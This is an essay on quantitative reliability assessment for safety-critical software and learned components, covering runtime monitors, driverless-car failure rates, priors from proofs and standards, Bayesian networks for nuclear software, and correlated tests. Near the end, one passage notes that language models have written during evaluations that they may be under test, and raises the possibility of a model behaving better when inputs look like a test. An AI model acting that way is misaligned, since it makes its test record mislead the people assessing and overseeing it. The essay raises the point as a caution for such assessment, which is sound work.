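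Two aircraft incidents show how hard it is to design a monitor that catches real faults without acting on false ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because a fault in a control computer had cut off their fuel, although other tanks held plenty. An independent unit detected the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed, a condition the designers probably added to prevent false alarms. In 1997, an Airbus A300 was falling through a series of stalls when its monitoring system detected a roll rate above 40 degrees per second. The rate was real, but the designers had considered it physically implausible, so the system treated the reading as a data fault and reset the equipment, which blanked the pilots' instruments during the emergency. The monitor had met its requirements, so a proof that its code satisfied them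 would not have revealed the problem.

Stopping a car unnecessarily can also be dangerous, because the car behind may hit it. Suppose a monitor makes one needless emergency stop every 10,000 miles, and one such stop in a million kills someone. These stops alone give a pfm of 10⁻¹⁰, which is nearly all of the engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and leaves little room for deaths from real dangers that the car misses.

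Some recent monitors limit false alarms by design. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a learned function that is supposed to show that a system will stay within safe states. The monitor accumulates evidence that the function is failing and stops the system when that evidence crosses a threshold. If the function is behaving as required, the probability of an alarm during one episode of operation stays below a level that the designer chooses. At a level of 1%, a million faultless car journeys could include 10,000 needless stops, so road use would require a far lower level. The guarantee does not limit the share of real dangers that the monitor misses.

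*LabGuard* (2026) describes software that turns written laboratory rules into monitors for a simulated robot. The monitors intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% and did not reduce the robot's success at its tasks. A laboratory robot can usually pause without serious consequences, unlike a car on a motorway.

### From the subsystem to the vehicle

For a reactor, shutting down is nearly always the right response, and a hard-wired system can detect most of the conditions that require it. A car's monitor has a harder task. Even one that brakes perfectly for obstacles ahead may be useless when the car pulls out in front of a lorry, because stopping there increases the danger.

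Define a hazard as a situation that will end in a fatal accident unless something intervenes. If the learned component creates hazards beyond the subsystem's abilities at a rate of u per mile, and hazards within its abilities at a rate of h per mile, then

pfm = u + h × q,

where q is the probability that the subsystem fails on a hazard it should be able to handle. Deaths from needless stops add a third term, which the following figures leave out. Verification mainly reduces q.

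Suppose the learned component alone would have a fatal accident every ten million miles, a pfm of 10⁻⁷, about nine times the human rate.

| Share of hazards the subsystem cannot catch | q | pfm from hazards it cannot catch | pfm from hazards it should catch | Total pfm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
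| 1% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If the subsystem cannot deal with 1% of hazards, reducing q from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ halves the total. Reducing q further, even to zero, makes almost no difference. Only the last row comes close to the engineering goal, and it requires a subsystem that can deal with 999 hazards in every 1,000.

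To support that row, the assessor has to show that hazards out of the subsystem's reach occur no more than about once in 10¹⁰ miles. This is itself an ultra-high reliability claim about the learned component rather than the subsystem, and testing it directly would take 30 billion miles.

### Adding up the doubts

An assessor can derive a prior confidence θ from the argument by listing the statements that must all be true for the car to meet its engineering goal and estimating the probability that each is false. The figures here are illustrative.

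| Statement | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The subsystem's code has no fault that matters | 3% |
| Its requirements call for braking when braking helps, and rarely otherwise | 3% |
| Its sensors and brakes work reliably enough | 2% |
| Hazards it cannot catch are rare enough | 2% |

The car can miss the goal only if at least one statement is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the doubts, 10%, so θ is at least 90%. This bound holds however the doubts are related. If they were independent, θ would be 90.4%, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 97%, but the assessor would need evidence to assume either relationship.

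In the driverless-car example, a θ of 0.90 required driving 69 million miles without a fatal accident. A proof that removed all doubt about the code would raise θ to 0.93 and cut the distance to 33 million miles. If the doubt about uncaught hazards were 10% instead of 2%, θ would be 0.82 and the distance 132 million miles. Once the code is well verified, a developer may therefore gain more from studying which hazards the subsystem misses than from another round of verification.

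Littlewood and Rushby's product can instead be used here to estimate the car's expected pfm before it has driven on the road. If the learned component alone has a pfm of 10⁻⁷ and there is a 10% chance that the subsystem does not help, the car's expected pfm is about 10⁻⁸, slightly better than the human rate. This estimate may help someone decide whether to begin road tests, but it does not change θ, because there is still a 10% chance that the car is far from its goal.

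### When the learned component improves

The monitor's coverage (the share of hazards that it turns into safe outcomes) depends on which hazards the learned component creates. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it an "illusory" solution to measure the two parts separately. Engineers using that method would estimate how often the learned component creates hazards, use simulation to find the monitor's coverage, and multiply the hazard rate by the share the monitor misses. When the learned component changed, they would measure only its hazard rate again and reuse the old coverage figure.

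The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained a neural network to drive and saved five versions of it at successive stages. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked objects by comparing successive scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and braked if the car was too close to an object to stop. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each scenario ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each crash with the monitor's brakes enabled for the last two seconds to see whether it would have prevented the crash.

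| Traffic and version of the driver | Crashes per km, driver alone | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, version 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Normal, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
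| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when both drove without the monitor, but 18% more often when both drove with it. Training had reduced the crashes that the monitor could prevent from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. An engineer who assumed that the monitor still prevented the same share of crashes as it had for version 2 would have underestimated version 5's crash rate with the monitor, averaged over all traffic conditions, by 39%.

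These figures come from a single course of training and a driver that crashed every few kilometres even at its best. With the monitor, version 5 was much safer than version 1, so training did help over the longer run. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur, and say it could be common or rare in real vehicles. A mature driver may behave differently. There is still reason to expect some loss of coverage, because training that removes frequent and obvious mistakes is likely to leave strange ones.

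The experiment probably overstates the monitor's benefit, because the monitor could prevent simulated crashes but not cause them. It raised false alerts on 0.4% to 1% of the occasions when no action was necessary. If each occasion is one frame of the simulation, which ran at ten frames a second, there was a false alert every 10 to 25 seconds on average, though alerts may come in bursts. In the heavier traffic, the false-alert rate doubled between versions 1 and 5.

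Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned component requires a new assessment of the whole vehicle. However, a proof about the monitor's code still holds after retraining if the code and its inputs have not changed. Only the doubt about uncaught hazards needs new evidence, and that doubt was just 2% in the illustrative table. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an unchanging subsystem might keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while its learned component evolves, but for the same reason they call this only a first approximation.

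### Monitors that use machine learning themselves

A monitor that does not use the car's learned model of its surroundings cannot recognise many dangers. A simple lidar program, for example, can detect an object 20 metres ahead, but not that the object is a child about to run. The learned model may contain such detail, and using it could help the monitor catch more hazards, but Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts about the model's accuracy would then apply to the monitor too.

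Much recent research accepts learned monitors in order to get wider coverage. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies monitoring to aircraft that land using cameras, explains that traditional monitors can treat a neural network as a black box and check safety rules using other sources of information. Such rules are much harder to write for the network's internal behaviour, so researchers have turned to monitors that learn from data. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) surveys monitoring methods for driving, including some that detect unfamiliar inputs and some that learn to predict failures. Its own monitor checks whether a driving model's planned path matches the manoeuvre the model has described in words. This check could expose an inconsistent model, but it would pass one that wrongly describes the road as clear and then drives straight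 on.

Learned monitors may well prevent accidents, but they cannot replace channel B in Littlewood and Rushby's argument, because nobody can credibly claim that a learned monitor is perfect. It has only a failure probability, and if its training data resemble the driver's, both are likely to fail in the same scenes. The argument then has to account for the covariance between their failures, which it had avoided. A developer can still put a learned monitor between the driver and the simple subsystem to reduce the number of hazards that reach the subsystem, but has to measure the benefit on the combined system.

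Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object to a wider shift in assurance from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and want assurance to focus again on the system around the learned component. For a driverless car, that system includes limits on where and how fast the car may drive. A lower speed limit shortens the stopping distance, so a simple braking monitor can handle more hazards without any change to the monitor or the learned component.

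## How much prior confidence the evidence can justify

The prior confidence of 90% in the driverless-car example came from illustrative doubts of 2% or 3% about each of four statements. For a real system, an assessor has to justify such figures from the developer's record, mathematical proof, compliance with a standard or expert judgement. Some of this evidence gives no number, and the rest seldom supports a prior confidence much above 95%.

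### The developer's record

Developers often argue that a new system deserves trust because their earlier ones have worked. Littlewood and Strigini put this argument into numbers in 1993. They treated each use of a development method as an independent trial, with the same unknown probability r that the product meets its requirement. An assessor with no opinion gives every value of r the same density. After n successes in n projects, the density is proportional to rⁿ, and the chance that the next project succeeds is the average of r:

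∫₀¹ rⁿ⁺¹ dr / ∫₀¹ rⁿ dr = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

| Past projects, all successful | Chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 98 | 99% |
| 998 | 99.9% |

Few companies have built 98 systems of one kind. The choice of prior matters here too, because with the Jeffreys prior 49 successes are enough for 99%.

In the driverless-car example, eight earlier designs that met the engineering goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per mile would justify the 90% prior confidence, but only if the assessor knows that all eight met it. Showing this for one design at 95% confidence takes about 27.5 billion miles without a fatal accident.

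Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, assumed that the pfds of similar products all come from one distribution, which the assessor learns about from the products' operating records. They therefore did not have to label each past product a success. In their example, three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. The results below use one of their weaker priors.

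| What the assessor has seen | Chance that the new product handles its next 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| The records of the three earlier products | 75% |
| 10 million failure-free demands on the new product | 96% |
| Both | 99% |

The 75% figure was almost identical for all eight weak priors they tried. They conjectured that for very long records it approaches n/(n+1), where n is the number of earlier products. If so, reaching 99% would take 99 earlier products. The earlier records are still worth having, since they cost the developer almost nothing and cut the remaining chance of failure from 4% to 1%.

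### Which systems count as similar

Both calculations assume that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They knew of no way to measure this similarity. Littlewood and Wright suggested treating two products as similar if an assessor who has seen neither in operation has no view about which will be more reliable.

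In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues thought the assumption most convincing for a product line, where one team uses the same tools and checks under similar budgets and deadlines. A broader group, such as all products that different companies have built to one standard, provides more examples but weaker evidence, because some companies may be better than others, some may not report every failure, and the assessor may unknowingly have picked the products that did well.

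Even in a genuine product line, a product that has never failed may be perfect or only very reliable. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know what proportion of a process's products are perfect. Their assessor starts out 95% confident that the proportion is at least 90%, and 90% confident that it is at least 99%. They kept the first version simple by giving every imperfect product the same known pfd, and they used the worst-case prior that fits both beliefs.

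| Pfd of an imperfect product | Earlier products | Failure-free demands on each | Doubt that at least 90% of products are perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 10 | 1 million | 2.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 1 million | 0.3% |

Ten thousand demands will expose almost any product that fails once in a thousand demands, so running the same ten products for longer adds almost nothing. Testing forty more products reduces the doubt by a factor of over 40. If imperfect products fail only once in a million demands, 10,000 demands will rarely distinguish them from perfect ones, so the assessor learns almost nothing.

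Nobody knows the pfd of an imperfect product, so the assessor also needs an opinion about how often the process makes a product that is imperfect but passes all its tests. When Zhao and colleagues allowed only one belief about this and one about the proportion of perfect products, a record without failures made the assessor less confident. Ten products without a failure raised the doubt from 5% to as much as 5.7%. This happens because the worst prior allows for a process that makes no bad products but slightly too few perfect ones, and a longer clean record makes such a process more likely.

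Adding a second belief about the proportion of perfect products, and a firm upper limit on the share of products that are imperfect but pass, can solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues imagined a regulator and a plant operator who apply this version to fifty earlier products. The regulator starts with a 10% doubt and the operator with 5%. If their upper limits are close, at 0.98% and 0.95%, they finish with doubts of 0.12% and 0.05%. If the regulator will accept only a limit of 9.8%, while the operator argues for 0.91%, the regulator finishes with a doubt of 11% and the operator still with 0.05%. They still disagree after the calculation, but they can see that the upper limit is the belief to argue about.

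Most developers of safety systems cannot offer fifty earlier products as evidence. One product that runs in many plants could supply more cases if each plant counts as one, but the result is then the chance that the product is perfect in a randomly chosen plant. An assessor cannot multiply that chance by the pfd of a second channel in one particular plant, because the proof that justifies the multiplication requires both figures to refer to the same plant.

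### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof does not depend on how many systems the developer has built, but Littlewood and Strigini identified two reasons it still leaves doubt. People and proof tools make mistakes, and a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better tools to reduce the mistakes but not the mismatch.

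Researchers who searched verified software for bugs found them mainly in what the proofs assumed or did not cover. Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, on random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of its central stages, about six processor-years of searching revealed errors only in parts that the proof did not cover. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. The bugs were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, in the specifications, and in the verification tools.

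These results justify high confidence in the verified code but little extra confidence in anything around it. They do not give a failure rate for proofs in general. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

Daniels and Tudor report a 2018 trial at Warwick University that compared ways of checking a design. The organisers planted 48 errors in six automotive functions. Three people looked for them independently, one by human review, one with a commercial analysis tool, and one with a formal tool made by D-RisQ, Tudor's company. All three found all 48. The formal tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and was 60% to 80% faster. The trial is good evidence that formal checking saves time. But finding all 48 errors only shows, with 95% classical confidence, that formal checking misses at most about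 6% of such errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

AI models can now write some of the proofs that used to require specialists. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a proof that passes is just as strong if a model wrote it. The main benefit is that developers can verify more code. But if a model also writes the formal statement of what the program should do, a person still has to check that the statement matches what the engineers want.

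### When the requirement is wrong

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The ground spoilers, which help keep a landing aircraft on the ground, and the thrust reversers, which help slow it, had deployed late. The software's requirements allowed them to deploy only when the struts of both main landing gears registered the aircraft's weight, because deploying them in flight would be dangerous. Like the A300's monitoring system, the software did what its requirements specified.

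Daniels and Tudor list three other accidents in which software correctly implemented a requirement that proved unsafe: an A320 overrun at São Paulo in 2007 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. But they say that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements.

This record suggests that requirements deserve more doubt than code. In the illustrative argument for the car, the assessor had 3% doubt about each. If a proof removed all doubt about the code, but a study of past accidents led the assessor to double the doubt about the requirements, θ would still be 90%. Formal methods can help with some requirements problems, because writing requirements in a mathematical language exposes contradictions and gaps. However, they cannot reveal that a landing aircraft may behave in a way nobody considered.

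### Compliance with a standard

IEC 61508 assigns safety functions to one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target range of failure probabilities and a list of recommended practices. For systems that act on demand, SIL 1 covers pfds from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ and SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Following the practices for SIL 4 does not by itself show that a product has a pfd below 10⁻⁴, because little hard evidence exists of how often the practices achieve the target. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of the standard still did not agree on what compliance entitled them to claim. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, also has software levels, but it explicitly states that a program's failure rate cannot be inferred from the level to which it was developed.

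The recommended practices are mostly meant to avoid faults, find them or prove their absence, so compliance, like a proof, is evidence for a probability of perfection. A higher SIL may well justify a higher θ, but it does not determine the failure rate that θ refers to. Littlewood and Strigini argued that linking practices directly to failure rates, as some standards do, confuses a bound on the failure rate with confidence in that bound.

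Daniels and Tudor believe that aviation's record fills the gap. They write that, after nearly 30 years of service, compliance with DO-178B and its successor DO-178C has proved sufficient to deal with software in aircraft certification. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, replied that this is itself a statistical argument but omits the statistics. Completing it would require showing that most of the certified systems achieved 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and that following the standard was the reason. The number of successes would then give a probability that the next aircraft type will succeed too.

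A single aircraft type cannot complete even the first step. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. If an onboard system never fails in that time, the rule of three supports a claim no stronger than 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is thirty times the limit. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service worldwide. If each flew 3,300 hours a year, together they would need about 34 years to accumulate 3 billion hours.

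Littlewood and Strigini call the record extraordinarily impressive. They would welcome even a rough estimate of how often compliance leads to the required reliability, because an assessor could use it as a prior. They expect this prior alone to leave too high a chance of catastrophic failure over the life of an aircraft type, but test results and operating experience could then reduce that chance.

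### Two arguments for the same claim

An assessor who has both a proof and a test record may hope that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Engineers call this combination a two-legged argument. If each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound, independently of the other, the chance that both are unsound is only 0.25%.

The legs usually share assumptions, however. The proof shows that the program meets its specification, and the test oracle often relies on the same specification to decide which outputs are correct. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each leg's 5% doubt come from the possibility that the specification is wrong. If the legs are otherwise independent, the chance that both are unsound is

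0.02 + 0.98 × (0.03 / 0.98)² ≈ 2.1%.

The second leg has cut the doubt by a little more than half, rather than by a factor of twenty. Making either leg more rigorous cannot reduce the doubt below 2%. A second oracle might reduce it further if different people derive it from the plant's physics rather than from the specification.

Littlewood and Wright studied a more detailed model in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments* (2007). In a fairly plausible example, adding a second leg reduced the doubt by two thirds. They also found that a second leg can reduce confidence in the claim even when all its evidence is favourable.

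Passing every test can lower confidence in a program if the test oracle may be faulty. For example, an assessor is 98% sure that the specification is right, in which case the program's pfd is 10⁻⁴. If the specification is wrong, the program is dangerous, but the oracle contains the same mistake and passes every test. In testing, the program appears to pass all 10,000 tests. A sound program would do that 37% of the time, and the dangerous one would always appear to. The assessor's confidence that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ therefore falls from 98% to 94.7%, because a perfect record is more likely with a faulty oracle than with a sound program.

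### Bayesian networks for nuclear software

Real assessments involve many more than two pieces of evidence, and several research groups have tried to combine them in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it directly influences. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. When the assessor enters an observation, such as a poor review, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities throughout the network.

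In *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) built a Bayesian belief network from the judgement of a person who assessed such systems for safety authorities. It covered the system requirements and the computer system specification, and took account of factors such as staff competence and commercial pressure. Its final output was a judgement about whether the specification was adequate, not a failure rate. The network took a great deal of expert time to complete. In *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) had to obtain one very large probability table from an expert before the model would run, and questioned how anyone should do this in general. A quantity with five influences, each high, medium or low,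 needs probabilities for 243 combinations.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) derives a failure probability from the quality of the development process. The model divides development into five phases. In each phase, the quality of the development work affects how many defects the developers introduce, and the quality of the checking affects how many they find. Undetected defects pass to the next phase. The model converts the number of defects remaining after the last phase into a failure probability, on the simplifying assumption that the two are proportional.

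Experts supplied most of the numbers in three rounds. They settled the model's structure in the first, the general probabilities in the second, and the details of two trial systems in the third. One system was at an American test reactor, and the other was a Korean prototype of a reactor protection system. The researchers adjusted some of the experts' figures using published data. For a program with medium quality throughout and a size of 50 function points (a measure based on what the software does), the model gave these averages.

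| Phase | Defects introduced | Defects left at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 19.7 | 4.1 |
| Design | 42.6 | 11.0 |
| Implementation | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| Testing | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Installation and checkout | 12.6 | 5.3 |

The developers introduce about 144 defects and remove most of them, leaving a mean of 5.3 with a standard deviation of 9.1. If the number of remaining defects follows a negative binomial distribution, a common model for skewed counts, the chance that none remain is about 37%. Some defects would be harmless, and a safety system should do better than medium quality, but 37% is far below the 90% in the driverless-car example.

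The experts also disagreed widely. Five of them estimated the typical number of defects per function point in the requirements phase at medium quality, and their answers were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0. The highest is more than 300 times the lowest. Leaving out the two most divergent opinions about each defect density reduced the estimated number of defects introduced during installation by 59%.

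The model's treatment of requirements is harder to accept than the spread of opinion. Raising the quality of requirements work from medium to high changed the final number of defects by only 0.04%, because the model assumes that later phases will catch nearly all the early mistakes. Better checking during installation reduced the number by 65%. But checks in later phases mostly compare the program with its requirements, so they would have passed the A320's landing logic at Warsaw. A count of defects also gives a misspelt message the same weight as a missing shutdown signal, unless the model accounts for severity.

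The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report describes the exercise as a feasibility test whose results are inappropriate for regulatory decisions. Idaho National Laboratory's *Redundancy guided System theoretic Hazard* (2024) describes BAHAMAS, a method for new software that combines a Bayesian network with techniques for estimating human error and failures that affect several channels at once. Such a network makes an assessor's reasoning visible and shows which beliefs most affect the result, but its output can be no better than the figures the experts supply.

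### Evidence about learned components

The argument for a driverless car also needed evidence that its learned component rarely creates hazards that the safety subsystem cannot catch. One source is robustness checking, which tests whether small changes to an input, such as slightly dimmer light in an image, alter the component's answer. For some neural networks, a tool can prove that no change within a stated limit alters the answer. Each proof applies only to one image and small changes to it, and is useful only if the original answer was right.

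To turn these checks into a failure probability, an assessor can divide the possible inputs into small regions and estimate the error rate in each:

pfd = the sum, over all regions, of (chance that an input falls in the region) × (error rate in the region).

Camera images vary in so many ways that an assessor can sample only a tiny share of the regions of possible images, and must also estimate how often images from each region occur on real roads. Most of the uncertainty may come from regions with no test images.

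Such tests also support only error rates far above the target. If a perception system correctly classifies 10,000 independent images, the rule of three gives an error rate below 3 × 10⁻⁴ per image. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour and processing ten images a second sees 1,440 images per mile, so this bound allows about 0.4 errors per mile. The most demanding example for the safety subsystem allowed at most one uncaught hazard in 10¹⁰ miles. Most errors are harmless because the next image corrects them. The car's safety depends on how often an error persists long enough to matter, and a test of separate images provides no evidence about that.

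Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to large language models. *HIP-LLM* (2025) defines their reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated operational profile. It groups tasks into domains and subdomains, so that results for one kind of task can inform estimates for related kinds. It also uses a set of priors rather than one, and reports a range of results. This is more informative than an average benchmark score, but the amount of testing still limits how much reliability can be claimed. A 99% chance of completing the next 1,000 tasks correctly requires a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ per task, and by the rule of three, showing that takes about 300,000 tasks without an error.

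### Whether design faults should have probabilities

Some engineers conclude from numbers like these that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Daniels and Tudor make the fullest case. They argue that a program's true reliability is either 1 or 0. They also object that faults cluster. In one library of numerical programs, about 80% of the components had no known defects. Finding a defect in a component is therefore a reason to expect more in the same component, and they know of no failure-rate model that accounts for this. They fear that a calculated figure will give false confidence, and would rather developers used formal methods and wrote better requirements.

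Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 reply distinguishes misuse of a model from a fault in it. A tester who ignores leap years has failed to sample the dates on which the program will run, which is a textbook mistake and no reason to abandon statistics. Ladkin's *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) similarly argues that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not satisfy the conditions for the Bernoulli model. Those conditions are plausible for a reactor protection system, since a year may pass between demands and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. At Sizewell B, statistical testing eventually supported the required pfd of 10⁻³ with high confidence.

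The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that the Bernoulli model may suit a simple software interlock that stores nothing between uses, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that no feasible test can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. A specialist panel assembled by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed that probabilities are meaningful for software failures even though the underlying process is basically deterministic.

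There is still no agreement on how to treat a system whose requirement is too strict to test. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described two groups who would leave out numerical probabilities. One group thought that demanding probabilities for design faults wasted money and encouraged self-delusion, and wanted stricter development practices instead. The other cited the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ to defend existing certification, which does not require a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the groups disagree about which practices are good enough. They argued that the groups can settle this only by asking which practices make dangerous failures less likely, which is a question about probability even if nobody states a figure.

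This reply is partly convincing, but the critics are right that a precise figure can hide how little evidence supports it, as the 300-fold disagreement among the nuclear experts shows. Stating a range for θ, as Salako and Muhammad suggest, would address that objection.

Developers could narrow the range by recording how often a proved property turns out to be false, and how many products at each SIL later reveal a dangerous fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought that commercial incentives to keep such information secret were part of the problem, and that certifying products on compliance alone gave companies little reason to collect it.

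## When the tests do not match future operation

A well-founded prior does not make up for misreading the test record. Most of the calculations so far have treated each demand or mile as an independent sample of future use. A clean record is weaker evidence than its length suggests when one failure may bring on another, when a car may meet different roads and weather after its tests, or when a company wants to use one version's record to support the next.

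### When one result affects the next

Software failures tend to cluster. A control program's input readings usually change gradually, so if they drift into a range that the program mishandles, they may stay there for some time. One failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this clustering with one extra number, λ, which here is the probability that the system fails on a demand if it failed on the previous one. The pfd is still x. If results are independent, λ equals x. If λ is higher than x, failures come in bursts and successes in long runs.

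For the overall pfd to remain x, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − λ)x / (1 − x). The probability of n demands without a failure is then

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ equals x, this reduces to the familiar (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 1, it is 1 − x however long the test lasts, because the system fails either on every demand or on none. A system with a pfd of 1% would then have a 99% chance of passing a million tests.

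If the assessor knew λ, they could easily correct for clustering by changing the rule of three to roughly 3 / [(1 − λ)p]. Bursts of failures last 1/(1 − λ) demands on average, so for the same pfd they begin less often than isolated failures would. To support a required pfd of 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs 30,000 demands without a failure if results are independent. With mild clustering (λ = 0.1), the number rises only to 33,000, but it reaches 300,000 if λ is 0.9 and 3 million if it is 0.99.

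A test without failures provides no direct evidence about what happens after a failure. In Salako and Zhao's approach, the assessor states a probability that the results are positively correlated, without having to decide whether they are independent, and uses CBI to find the worst prior for x and λ together. If the result is close to the one that assumes independence, the assumption was harmless. If it is much worse, the assessor needs better evidence about how the tests work.

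Salako and Zhao tried this on three assessors whose priors all had a mean pfd of 10⁻⁴ but differed in their confidence that the pfd was no higher than this bound, which ranged from 60% to 83%. Each assessor allowed a 5% chance of positive correlation and a 5% chance of negative correlation, in which failures are more spread out than they would be by chance. Allowing for negative correlation had no visible effect. Allowing for positive correlation made little difference at first, but as successes accumulated, confidence in the bound stopped rising and eventually fell towards zero. Confidence stayed close to the value calculated assuming independence for longest when the assessor had started out most confident.

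These assessors had to supply a complete prior for the pfd. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, by the same two researchers, needs only a prior confidence θ that the pfd is no greater than an engineering goal ε. The table applies its formula to an assessor who is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim that it is at most 10⁻⁴. In the last column, the assessor is 75% confident that the system is perfect.

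| Demands without a failure | Confidence if results are certainly independent | With a 1% doubt about independence | With the same doubt, if the system may be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 200,000 | over 99.99% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.99% | 34% | 98.7% |

The fall in the third column has the same cause as some of the stranger CBI results for fatal accidents. The worst prior puts the good system exactly at 10⁻⁵, where it has less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 demands without failure. It puts the 1% doubt on a system just worse than 10⁻⁴ whose results are perfectly correlated, and which would almost certainly complete them. A longer clean record therefore favours the bad system more strongly. A perfect system always passes, so a longer record never counts against it, but no test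 can distinguish it from a perfectly correlated one, and confidence levels off at 98.7%.

Most people who saw 500,000 successes would conclude that the pfd was well below 10⁻⁵, and the assessor could avoid the collapse by justifying a belief about lower values. It is still reasonable to suspect the tests, because a test generator that produces only easy demands, or a test oracle that misses failures, will also yield a long run of successes. Language models have sometimes written during an evaluation that it might be a test. If a model behaves better when its inputs look like a test, its test record may reveal little about its behaviour in use.

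A very small doubt about independence can greatly weaken a claim. In another of the paper's examples, a system has passed 100,000 tests, and the assessor wants the lowest pfd that can be claimed with 99% confidence. If the assessor assumes independence, that pfd is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises it to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

A short calculation explains the sudden jump. A prior confidence of 70% in a pfd of 10⁻⁵ reproduces the first figure. A system with that pfd has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 independent tests, so its weight falls from 0.70 to 0.26. The weight of the perfectly correlated system stays at about 0.0035. The odds can therefore be no better than about 74 to 1, but 99% confidence requires 99 to 1. If the doubt were 0.2%, the odds could reach almost 130 to 1, and the assessor could still claim 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor must therefore argue that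 the doubt is below about 0.25%, and further successes make that harder to argue.

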